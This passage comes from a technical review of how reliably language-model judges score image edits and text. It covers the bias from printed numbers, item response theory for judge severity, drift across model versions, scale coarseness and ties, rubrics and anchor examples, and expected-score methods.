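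The paper's abstract describes the effect of the printed numbers as 2.5 times larger than that of severe image degradation. That ratio compares their average effect on Qwen3-VL-4B (2.09 points) with the model's average response to six kinds of blur and compression (0.85 points), some of them mild. The heaviest blur, which made photographs nearly unrecognisable, lowered the model's scores by 2.15 points, so it is fairer to conclude that a printed number can affect scores about as much as severe degradation does.

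For judges of edits, this could matter when the requested change is text, such as a new rating on a restaurant sign or a score on a scoreboard, because a number can then appear in the image without anyone intending an attack. No one has tested how strongly it would affect a larger judge that also sees the source image and the instruction.

### Separating a judge's severity from an edit's quality

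Low scores may mean that the judge is strict or that the edits are poor, and an average score can't tell these apart. Item response theory was developed for a similar problem in exams, where a low mark may come from a weak student or a hard question. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply one of its models, the graded response model, to judges:

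P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the quality of the edit, βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or more, and α is how sharply the judge separates good edits from bad ones. A severe judge has high thresholds βₖ. For example, if two judges both have α = 2, an edit with θ = 0.5 has a 73% chance of getting at least 8 from a judge whose threshold for that score is 0, but a 27% chance from a judge whose threshold is 1.

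The statistical model needs several scores for each edit. Choi and colleagues obtained them by using four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typing errors in five words, one with extra line breaks and one with five words replaced by synonyms. Each version has its own thresholds and α, but all four share one θ per edit. They tested seven judge models on text tasks and on images from ImagenHub, using VIEScore's prompts, including the one for text-guided editing.

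For each prompt wording, researchers measured how much the estimated quality varies among items that got the same score. They then divided the standard deviation of this variation across wordings by its mean, and accepted a result of up to 0.10. Text judges mostly stayed below 0.30, but the results with VIEScore's prompts ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, all above the limit. Larger models were no steadier than smaller ones on the images. A misspelt word or a synonym can therefore change which edits get a score of 6.

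Yet each judge's estimates of image quality (θ) were quite precise. Differences among the images accounted for 80% to 96% of their variance, and uncertainty in the estimates accounted for the rest. Choi and colleagues take this to mean that a judge ranks images reliably once the prompt is fixed. But θ is estimated from the judge's own scores, so it reflects that judge's standard of quality. On text-guided edits, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only −0.13 to 0.12, and the researchers suggest that the judges assess something different from what people assess.

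That conclusion may be too strong. Ku and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.38 between GPT-4o's overall scores and human ratings of text-guided edits from the same collection. For the same model, Choi and colleagues reported −0.03 for semantic consistency and 0.07 for perceptual quality. Using separate scores instead of an overall score seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The two studies may have matched scores to human ratings differently, and the near-zero figures are weak evidence until the difference is explained.

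Their method also can't show whether a judge is stricter than people. It estimates quality separately from the judge's scores and from the human ratings, and both times it sets the average near zero, which removes any constant offset. Measuring severity requires a single model for all the raters. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used one to study the grading of school essays:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − s − d − tₖ

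Pₖ is the probability of score k, θ is the essay's quality, s is the judge's severity, d is the difficulty of the criterion and tₖ is the difficulty of the step from one score to the next. Twelve judges graded the same 977 Portuguese essays, and human scores fixed the zero point. The most and least severe judges were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1000, but this difference barely showed in their correlations with the human scores, which were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

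### New versions of the same judge

Replacing a judge with a newer version can change its severity, its rankings or both. The evidence for this comes from judging text. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same companies. Severity changed in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1000-point scale, and agreement with human scores changed in four.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, studied whether upgrades make judges more accurate, mostly at choosing the better of two answers. Among four sizes of Qwen3, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a significant gain after correction for multiple tests. None of the nine comparisons between successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models showed a significant difference. This is good evidence that a newer judge isn't necessarily better, but accuracy at choosing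 between two answers can't show whether a judge's scores stay the same after an upgrade.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) directly compared the scores that old and new model versions gave the same machine-learning research proposals. It used three pairs of open models with the exact weights fixed. The table gives average shifts in standard deviations of the scores. The last two columns give the share of the old version's top 30% that the new one replaced, and the share of pairs tied.

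| Upgrade | Average shift | Kendall correlation between versions | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Part of the reordering is noise, because scoring the proposals twice with the same model version also changes which ones rank in the top 30%. Upgrading the model replaced more of that top group than rescoring did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

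Gemma's average shift was small and could be chance, but large shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. Stretching the old scale could produce this pattern without changing the order, although Zhang and Yang treat it as a sign that the order changed. The Kendall correlation of 0.51 between versions is better evidence of a changed order, since two runs of the same Qwen or Gemma version correlated at 0.68 or higher.

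The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and the number of defects it listed distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so it failed only in turning its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and on a set of code reviews the same model separated good from bad. A judge that passes a test on one task or prompt may therefore fail on another.

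A newer version of a model can be stricter or more lenient than the older one. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the proposals, while the new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal hardly narrowed the gap, so the versions probably differ in how they score, not only in the facts available to them.

If judges of image edits drift in similar ways, a leaderboard that changes its judge would have to rescore old editors' images before comparing those editors with new ones. A developer can watch for drift by scoring a fixed set of edits at regular intervals. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100.

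Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls before it goes into use. Under their test, the new version should not replace the old if more than half its scores have the same value or it barely separates good items from bad ones. If it passes that check but the ranking has changed by more than repeated runs of either version would explain, everything needs scoring again. Otherwise, it is enough to re-link the two scales with human-rated items. They settled the cutoffs after seeing much of their data, so the cutoffs would need checking on image edits before anyone relied on them.

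## Coarse and fine scoring scales

A judge that gives two edits the same score may score them differently on a scale with more points. A finer scale doesn't correct an offset, though. A judge that scores edits one point too high in whole numbers usually still scores them one point too high when it can use tenths.

### Ties caused by rounding

Some judges of edits have very few scores to choose from. ImgEdit-Judge, which *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026) uses to compare editors, returns a whole number from 1 to 5 for each of three criteria. Suppose a judge's exact assessments of three edits are all one point above people's ratings, and the judge then has to round them:

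| Edit | People | Judge, exact | Whole points | Half points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Average | 3.07 | 4.07 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

When the judge scores in whole points, the three edits tie, but half points let it rank them correctly. Its average score is about one point too high on both scales. With a pass mark of 3.5, it accepts all three edits on either scale, but people would accept none.

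Rounding matters most when the judge is otherwise precise. It adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 steps (1/√12). If the judge's other random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 steps, the total is √(0.5² + 0.29²), or 0.58 steps, so a much finer scale would reduce the total by only 13%. If the other errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 steps, the finer scale would reduce the total by two-thirds.

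Combining several coarse scores also produces a finer one. VIEScore's overall score, which combines two whole numbers, can take 43 values on a 0–10 scale and 226 on a 0–25 scale. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for images made from text, has its judge give only 0, 1 or 2 on each of 56 narrow criteria, then averages the results into a score from 0 to 100.

### EditScore's test of score ranges

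Luo and colleagues tested four scoring ranges on EditReward-Bench before choosing 0–25. The table shows the share of the 1,238 overall-quality pairs that each judge ranked in the same order as people did.

| Judge | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–25 | 0–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.691 | 0.701 | 0.705 | 0.689 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.755 | not tested |
| EditScore-7B | 0.605 | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.629 |

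All three judges did better on the 0–20 and 0–25 scales than on 0–10, and the two tested on 0–30 did worse there. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to a very wide range making the number harder to predict. Changing the scale had about as much effect as asking for reasons before the score, which raised accuracy by 0.010 for GPT-4.1, 0.014 for GPT-5 and 0.038 for EditScore-7B.

Because EditReward-Bench contains no human ratings, the table can't show whether a wider range moved the judges' scores closer to people's or further away.

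### How the test counts ties

Luo and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the preferred edit gets the higher score, so a tie counts as an error. A judge could therefore gain accuracy on a finer scale without detecting anything new, because if it breaks its ties at random, it will get half of them right. Random tie-breaking would account for GPT-4.1's gain of 1.4 percentage points between the 0–10 and 0–25 scales if it occurred on 2.8% of pairs, and for EditScore-7B's gain of 5.4 points if it occurred on 10.8%.

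Ties can easily be that common. In *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the open model Qwen3-VL 8B scored pairs from the same benchmark on a 0–10 scale. It ordered 58.3% of them correctly, tied 23.5% and got 18.2% wrong. Its accuracy is 70% if ties get half credit, as random tie-breaking would give on average, and 76% if ties are excluded. *GenArena* describes the ties and errors together as a 41.7% error rate, but more than half of that is ties.

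Ties can also push a judge's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. EditScore-7B ranked only 28% of portrait beautification pairs correctly. For one edit with the instruction "Make the man handsome", its output described no visible difference and gave 0 for semantic consistency, which makes the overall score 0. If the other edit in a pair also gets 0, the two tie, and the benchmark counts the tie as an error. Averaging scores over four passes raised accuracy on portrait beautification to 57%.

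Averaging four whole-number scores reduces noise and also breaks ties, because the average can fall on a quarter point. Breaking ties seems to matter for EditScore-7B. Averaging raised its accuracy by about 13 percentage points on instruction following and consistency, where the benchmark uses a single sub-score, but by 7 points on overall quality, where many more values are possible and ties should be rarer.

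### Whether the gaps exceed noise

The differences between the 0–20 and 0–25 ranges are tiny and give no reason to prefer either. GPT-4.1 got about five more pairs right on 0–25, EditScore-7B got two or three more, and GPT-5 got about six fewer.

GPT-4.1's gain over the 0–10 range is 17 pairs. Changing the range probably made some verdicts right and others wrong, and a net gain of 17 is statistically significant only if fewer than about 6% of all verdicts changed in either direction. For GPT-5's gain of 0.030 on the 0–20 range, the limit is about 29%, and the share of changed verdicts is more likely to be below that. EditScore-7B's gain of 67 pairs would be significant however many verdicts changed.

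These calculations treat the pairs as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Five edits of one picture can supply up to ten pairs, so one badly judged edit can affect several of them. EditScore-7B learned each range from its training data, so differences between training runs may also affect its results.

Another table in the paper indicates how much noise remains. It has the same caption and covers the same models and benchmark, but lists 0.695 instead of 0.705 for GPT-4.1, 0.748 instead of 0.755 for GPT-5, and 0.664 instead of 0.659 for EditScore-7B. Luo and colleagues do not explain the differences. For GPT-4.1, the difference is more than half as large as the gain from the wider range. The case for a range wider than 0–10 is therefore good for EditScore-7B, fair for GPT-5 and weak for GPT-4.1.

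### How many levels a judge uses

A judge with 101 possible scores may use very few of them. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 text answers in five formats. The 0–100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. That is two to three times as many as a 1–5 scale, although the 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many possible scores. With 7 to 12 equally used levels, two unrelated answers would tie 8% to 14% of the time. Answers to the same prompt tend to be more alike, so they would probably tie more often.

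*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case from the grading of Thai law essays. Claude Haiku 4.5 could give half points, but all 15 of its scores on the essays used to compare graders were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the problem was how it used the scale.

When Landesberg grouped GPT-5's 0–100 scores for text answers into 20 bins, the tie rate and the quality of best-of-four selection hardly changed, because the model was already using only about 20 values. But when GPT-5 saw 3,662 tied pairs side by side, it nearly always chose one answer, and 78.5% of its choices were correct. A finer scale can't separate such answers if the judge keeps returning the same few numbers.

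Some measures of rank correlation hide this problem. Kendall correlation has two common versions, which treat ties differently:

τₐ = (C − D) / N

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − Tⱼ)(N − Tₕ))

C is the number of pairs the judge puts in the right order, D the number it puts in the wrong order, N the number of all pairs, Tⱼ the number the judge ties, and Tₕ the number people tie. Suppose people rank four edits without ties, and a pass/fail judge passes the best two and fails the others. The judge orders four pairs correctly and ties two, so τₐ is 0.67 and τ_b is 0.82. A judge with a finer scale that gets five pairs right and one wrong scores 0.67 on both. The pass/fail judge therefore scores higher on τ_b, although it leaves the choice between the top two edits to chance.

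In Gondara and colleagues' data, the pass/fail format ranked first of the five by τ_b but last by τₐ and by agreement on the best answer. They also used the scores to select training data and fine-tuned 66 models. Models trained on selected data did better than those trained on random data, but the researchers could detect no difference among the formats, so a finer scale had no measurable benefit for selecting data.

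### Shifts caused by the range itself

Changing the scoring range can shift a judge's scores but doesn't reliably correct them. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) compared ranges by converting every score to a 0–100 scale. On a 1–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score, which converts to 100, in 78.9% of its evaluations. On an unusual range from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to 80. The model seems to give certain numbers more often, regardless of where the range starts and ends.

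Ranges that end in a round number caused smaller shifts, but about 14% to 16% of the converted scores still differed by more than 10 points from the model's scores on a 0–100 scale. A developer who replaces a 0–10 scale with a 0–25 scale therefore can't simply convert a pass mark of 8 to 20.

GPT-5-mini also inflated its scores for image edits by 0.58 points on a 1–7 scale. Another range might change this inflation, but the change would come from the model's tendency to give certain numbers, not from more accurate prediction of human judgments.

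### Absolute agreement on three text scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 25 items from each of six text benchmarks, covering subjects such as toxicity, moral choices and the quality of summaries. Twelve graduate students and six models rated all 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. The researchers then compared each item's average human rating with its average model score.

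Their main measure is an intraclass correlation (ICC), which falls when one group scores higher than the other or uses a narrower range. For two sets of scores on n items, it is

ICC = (MSᵢ − MSₑ) / (MSᵢ + MSₑ + (2/n)(MSᵣ − MSₑ))

where MSᵢ measures the variation between items, MSᵣ the difference between the two sets' averages, and MSₑ the remaining disagreement. For the inflated judge in the earlier example, which had a rank correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.99, the ICC is only 0.30.

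| Scale | ICC, people and models | Mean absolute error, share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10, but the differences were modest. With 150 items, a rough 95% interval around the 0–5 scale's ICC of 0.853 runs from 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the results for both other scales. The comparison is more precise than this interval suggests because every scale was used on the same items, but the order varied between benchmarks. The 0–5 scale had the highest ICC on four of the six, 0–100 on judging whether two sentences mean the same, and 0–10 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

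The study doesn't test whether coarse scales are better than fine ones, because raters could use fractions on all three. A 0–5 scale with fractions can have as many levels as a 0–100 scale without them. If fineness were the cause of the differences, the middle range should also fall between the other two, but it falls below both.

The human raters seem to account for part of the weak result on the 0–10 scale. The six men's ratings were less consistent with one another on that scale (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904) or 0–100 (0.898), while the women's were about as consistent as on 0–5. The models' agreement with the men was 0.088 lower on 0–10 than on 0–5, but their agreement with the women was only 0.026 lower. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on either other scale. Because people and models switched scales together, a drop in agreement between them can't show which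 of them changed.

*PersistBench* (2026), a study of how language models use stored memories, offers weaker evidence for short scales. Three judges gave identical scores to 40.0% of items with a 5-point rubric and 34.5% with a 6-point one. But the test had 30 items, so the gap is about two items, and judges are less likely to agree exactly when they have more scores to choose from.

Luo and colleagues and Li, Zhao and colleagues can both be right, because EditScore's test measures whether a judge puts two edits in the right order, while the text study measures whether models and people give the same scores. A wider range can break ties and raise ranking accuracy while scores stay just as inflated or become more inflated. The two studies also share only the 0–10 range, since Luo and colleagues tested nothing below it and Li, Zhao and colleagues tested nothing between 0–10 and 0–100.

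### An experiment that would settle the matter

Most 2026 work that varies a judge's scale concerns text. An experiment on image edits would need to vary the numeric range and the number of levels separately. The same judge could score the same edits on 0–5 and 0–100, with either 6 or 101 permitted values on each range and otherwise identical prompts. Several people would rate each edit once, on one fixed scale, so that only the judge's scale changes.

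*ACE-LoRA* checked the judge's scores as well as its rankings in a small study of 90 edits, but it used only one scoring scale.

For ranking, researchers should report the share of ties, accuracy on untied pairs, and accuracy with half credit for ties. If a finer scale improves accuracy only when ties count as errors, it has added no useful information. For calibration, researchers would convert all scores to the human scale and compare offset, compression and scatter. Repeated runs on each scale would show how much the scores vary by chance.

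Detecting small effects would take a lot of data. If changing the scale alters whether the judge is right on 20% of pairs, a gain of 1.4 percentage points, like GPT-4.1's, only just becomes significant with about 3,900 independent pairs. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 8,000. An offset of half a point is much easier to detect. An easy first step would be to have GPT-5-mini rescore the edits that people have already rated from 1 to 7, using several other scales.

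## Rubrics and anchor examples

A finer scale gives a judge more numbers to choose from but doesn't tell it what any of them means. A developer can add that information in three ways:

- A list of criteria names what to check, such as whether the car is blue and whether anything else has changed. It doesn't set the cost of a flaw, so two judges can find the same flaws and still give different scores.
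- A score description ties a number to something visible in the picture.
- A scored example is a finished edit shown to the judge together with its score. It can convey a standard that is hard to put into words, such as how much warping is acceptable, but the judge has to work out which features earned the score.

VIEScore's scale for overediting describes only 0 and 10. For the earlier photo of a red car in front of a white garage, with the instruction to make the car blue, a fuller scale might be:

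| Score | What the edited picture shows |
|---|---|
| 10 | Only the car's paint has changed |
| 8 | A little blue has spread onto the ground beside the car |
| 6 | Part of another object has changed, such as a section of the garage door |
| 3 | Several other objects have changed |
| 0 | The scene is completely different |

On this scale, a partly blue garage door gets a 6. The developer would turn that description into a scored example by adding the picture, labelled 6.

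Anchors like these make a judge more consistent, but they calibrate its scores only if they match how people rate edits. If people would give the partly blue door a 4, a judge that follows the table perfectly will score it two points too high. The scores on example edits should also come from people.

### Three prompts for the same edits

Liu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade their edits using three prompts with the same 1–7 scale. The basic prompt asks one question about each factor. The second adds descriptions of scores 1, 4 and 7. For unchanged regions, a 4 means small artifacts exist but most regions are intact, and a 7 means no unintended change is visible.

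The third version uses a separate prompt for each category of factors. Each prompt lists what to examine and describes what deserves a high score (6–7) or a low one (1–3). The paper calls this version "example guided", but the examples are written descriptions, not scored images.

The fourth row of this table subtracts the square of the average inflation from the mean squared error.

| | Basic | Score descriptions | Category prompts with examples |
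|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.882 | 0.932 | 0.929 |
| Mean squared error | 1.750 | 1.943 | 1.829 |
| Average inflation | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Squared error without the inflation | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.206 | 0.195 | 0.267 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The category prompts improved the ranking and removed a third of the inflation, but the absolute error did not fall. The judge spread its scores more widely, which made some errors larger. For example, the standard deviation of its scores for how well action edits matched the instruction was 0.20 with the basic prompt and 1.17 with the category prompts, compared with 1.13 for people's ratings.

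Ranking and inflation also improved on different factors. For instruction alignment, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.48, while inflation barely changed (0.92 to 0.90). For the six edit-quality factors, inflation fell from 0.33 to 0.06, but the average correlation stayed at 0.15. A better prompt can therefore improve the ranking without reducing inflation, or the reverse.

Adding descriptions of the scores 1, 4 and 7 made the inflation worse. The average score for realistic scale rose from 6.47 to 6.85, close to the maximum of 7. One possible reason is that the descriptions reserve a 7 for edits without visible flaws, so a judge that misses an edit's flaws would probably give it a 7 rather than a 6.

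Pairwise accuracy for realistic scale was then exactly zero, probably because the judge tied these pairs and ties counted as failures. If so, some of the gain from the category prompts may come from fewer ties rather than better discrimination.

The gain can't be credited to the examples alone, because the category prompts also differ from the basic one in length, in the number of separate calls and in their instructions on what to examine. The difference of 0.06 in Spearman correlation, measured on 95 edits, could also be chance.

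The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which prompt is best. Liu and colleagues write in one passage that the basic prompt "consistently achieves the best result" and in another that the category prompts agree best with people. They defend the basic prompt partly by saying that it brings the judge's average close to people's in more cases, but their published averages show the opposite. The two averages are within half a point of each other in 34 of the 72 combinations of factor and kind of edit with the category prompts, and in 23 with the basic prompt.

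The basic prompt has the lowest overall error and most resembles what the human raters saw. It is slightly better for developers who use the raw scores, but the category prompts are better for those who need a ranking.

### One scored example in the prompt

Lail and Markham (2026) tested a real scored example in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, but with text rather than images. For each of about 1,700 questions, GPT-5.4 scored four answers from 1 to 10. A verdict counted as correct only if the right answer alone got the highest score.

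Before each answer to be judged, the prompt showed an example answer to a different question, with its score. The example was a correct answer (high), an incorrect one (low), or one of each (both). In a fourth variant, the example came from a different category of question, such as safety instead of mathematics. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

| | No example | Low | Both | High | Cross-category |
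|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 71.7% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Average of eight scores | 81.5% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

All four variants helped a little when the judge scored each answer once. The low example helped most, and Lail and Markham suggest that a judge may distinguish an answer from a known bad one more easily than it matches an answer to a known good one. But the 95% interval around the baseline is about two points either way, so the low example's lead could be chance. Averaging eight scores helped far more than any example did, and using an example as well made almost no further difference.

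A single sentence of criteria for each category worked better. For mathematics, the criteria were valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. Accuracy was 74.7% with one score and 83.6% with eight. Part of every gain may come from breaking ties, since the baseline judge gave the top score to more than one answer on about a fifth of the questions.

This experiment does not measure score calibration. The judge saw the same example before all four answers to a question, so an example that raised all four scores equally would not change the verdict. The example's score also came from GPT-5.4 rather than from people, so it includes any offset in that model's scores.

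### A rubric fixed in advance

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) use human scores after the judge has finished. Their method, RULERS, grades text in three steps.

1. A language model converts a human rubric into a detailed checklist with score anchors. The method then locks this checklist and reuses it for every text in the task.
2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text, which software checks where it can. The share of possible points becomes a score for each trait. On a 1–6 scale, marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 earn 6 of 10 points, so the score is 1 + 0.6 × 5, or 4.
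3. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored texts converts the trait scores into a final score.

The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between judge and human scores) / (the same quantity when the scores are paired at random)

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, and inflated scores lower it.

The next table gives κ for GPT-4o-mini. "Direct" means the judge read the raw rubric and returned one score. "Direct, aligned" adds a correction fitted to human scores the same way as in RULERS.

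| Texts | Direct | Direct, aligned | RULERS, rubric not locked | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.677 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.341 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.506 | 0.529 |
| Sentences written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.548 | 0.614 |

Correcting the direct scores closed between a third and just over half of the gap to RULERS. The rest must come from the earlier steps, which gave the correction better inputs. On the summaries, however, this advantage depended on having enough human scores. With 100 human-scored texts instead of 200, corrected direct scores reached 0.374 and RULERS reached 0.339.

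The evidence for locking the rubric is weaker. When the judge interpreted the raw rubric afresh each time, agreement fell on all four datasets, but by only 0.02 to 0.07, and the published standard errors are too large for any single drop to be convincing. Hong and colleagues also removed the final mapping to the distribution of human scores, but that version still used a regression fitted to human scores. The study therefore can't show whether a fixed rubric calibrates a judge without human data.

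A judge of image edits could use a locked checklist too, but the evidence would be harder to check. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in an essay more easily than it can confirm that a garage door is still white. So if the judge misses a blue patch on the door, it will give the wrong mark however precise the checklist is.

### The unedited image as a zero

Anchors can also go into a judge's training data. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) noticed in *ADIEE* that datasets made for training image editors already contain examples for both ends of a scale. The reference edit is a known success, and the source image shows a common failure, in which the editor returns the image unchanged.

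The researchers used the unedited image to find other failures automatically. For each output, they compared the change in the picture with the change that the instruction implies:

similarity = cos(edited image − source image, target caption − source caption)

CLIP, a network that places pictures and text in the same space, represents the images and captions as lists of numbers. An unedited image gets a value of 0. An output with a negative value has moved in the wrong direction, so its training score is 0. An output also gets a training score of 0 if it resembles the reference edit less than nearly all the unedited images do, according to both CLIP and a second network.

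Other rules set the remaining scores. Outputs from two of the better editors get 0.5 if their similarity is below 0.2. For a sequence of edits, the score is the share of instructions completed, so a picture with one of four requested changes gets 0.25. A picture with all the requested changes plus later, unrequested ones gets 0.5.

The two ends of this scale are well founded, but the middle is mostly convention. People may not think a picture with half the requested changes deserves half marks. The researchers also gave 0 to every output of four weak editors, although they acknowledge that a few may be better than that. A judge trained on these labels could learn to score too low.

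The resulting judge, based on an open model with 8 billion parameters, ranks edits fairly well. On ImagenHub, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.345 with human ratings, compared with 0.036 for the same model without this training and 0.382 for GPT-4o. On AURORA-Bench, its correlation was 0.473, compared with 0.404 for GPT-4o. But the tests measure only correlation and pairwise accuracy, so they don't show whether the zero anchor brought the scores closer to people's. They also don't separate the anchor's effect from that of the other training data.

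### Whether anchors pull scores toward themselves

An anchor may distort the scores it is supposed to fix. Suppose a judge moves every score a fraction w of the way toward the score a of an example:

new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × a

With w = 0.2 and an example scored 4, a score of 9 becomes 8 and a score of 2 becomes 2.4. The order stays the same, but the scores move closer to 4.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. While grading a financial advice assistant, they added one example of a 4-point response to the prompt, and the scores of unrelated responses shifted. They give no figures for this case, but it led them to test five judges on text.

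In one test, the prompt included a reference answer to the question being graded, marked as worth 5 out of 5. Adding this answer changed 35% to 49% of the scores, and the average change across all responses was 0.4 to 0.8 points. In nine of ten comparisons, it changed more scores than reordering the score descriptions or replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals did.

These figures show that a reference matters, but because they combine increases and decreases, they don't show that it pulls scores toward 5. Some of the changes may be improvements, since a good reference answer gives the judge information about what is correct. Others may be noise that rerunning the same prompt would also produce.

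Evidence from images is also indirect. The edit judges that Huang and colleagues tested gave higher ratings after reading invented praise, and small models moved their scores toward numbers printed on photographs. In both cases the misleading information was about the picture being graded, whereas an anchor example shows a different picture.

The order of written score descriptions can bias a judge's scores. When Li, Dou and colleagues listed the descriptions from 5 to 1 rather than 1 to 5, between 20% and 46% of the scores changed. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that models judging text favour scores in certain positions in the list, and that the preferred position varies by model. The researchers detected this by rotating the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. Averaging a judge's scores over the rotations should cancel much of the preference,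 but it requires more calls to the model.

To test the pull directly, researchers could show a judge the same example edit with different scores attached, such as 3 in one run and 8 in another, and then have it grade a fixed set of edits that people have rated. A judge that uses the example as a standard should grade more strictly when the example has a score of only 3, so its scores would be lower in that run even without any pull. The spread of the scores would help separate the two effects, because a stricter standard would lower most scores by a similar amount, while a pull would also bring the highest and lowest scores closer together.

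## Float-valued ratings

Even with a good rubric, a judge that gives whole-number scores leaves many edits tied. To get fractional scores, researchers ask the judge for a decimal such as 4.3, average several whole-number scores for the same edit, or calculate the expected score from the probability the model gives to each possible score.

Any of these can break ties. None of them uses human ratings, so they can remove an offset only by accident.

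### The expected score

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Before it writes each token, it gives every possible token a probability. At the point where the score belongs, the expected score is

E = Σ k·p(k)

where k runs over the permitted scores and p(k) is the probability of score k. If other tokens also have some probability, each p(k) is first divided by the sum of them all, so that they add up to 1.

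Here is an example with two edits on a 1–5 scale:

| Edit | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Written score | Expected score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.40 | 2.7 |

The expected score for edit A is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.25. A judge that writes its most likely score gives both edits a 4, but the expected score ranks B higher, as people do. In this example, the expected scores are too high by about 1.7 points on average, compared with 1.4 for the most likely scores.

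The average of sampled scores approaches the expected score, provided the judge gives each score as often as its probability implies, but it does so slowly. With four samples of each edit, B has the higher average 52% of the time, A has it 26% of the time, and they tie 22% of the time. It would take about 90 samples of each edit for B to have the higher average 95% of the time.

### From text to image captions

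The method became known through G-Eval, a 2023 technique for judging text. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model first writes its own evaluation steps. G-Eval then calculates the expected score on a 1–5 scale and divides it by 5. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.2 instead of 0, which matters when comparing the result with human ratings on a 0–1 scale.

FLEUR applied the idea to image captions in 2024, with the open model LLaVA as the judge. *G-VEval* (2024) did the same with GPT-4o, which gives reasons before its score. The reasons complicate the calculation, because the probabilities of the scores depend on what the model has just written. The full expected score is an average over all the reasons R it might have given:

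E = Σ P(R) · E(score given R)

Reading the probabilities once gives an expected score based on only one set of reasons. *G-VEval* treats this score as a good approximation because, in its experiments, the score varied little between sets of reasons.

*DISCODE* (Inoue, Goto and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem with caption judges. Its judge writes a score from 0.0 to 1.0, and the method calculates the expected value of the digit after the decimal point. The model often gives too much probability to the digit 0, even when it writes a high score. For example, if it gives 0.50 to the digit 7, 0.20 each to 6 and 8, and 0.10 to 0, the stray 0 pulls the expected digit down to 6.3.

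Their correction combines the model's probabilities p₀ with a bell curve q centred on the digit that the model wrote:

p(k) ∝ p₀(k)^(1/α) · q(k)^((1−α)/α)

The number α sets the balance between the two and changes with the written score so that the curve counts for more near the ends of the scale. With α = 0.5, the 0 in the example loses nearly all its probability and the expected digit becomes 7.0. The formula needs only the probabilities of the ten digits, so it should work with any service that returns them, even though Inoue and colleagues write that the method can't be used with closed models such as GPT-4o because it needs the model's internal features.

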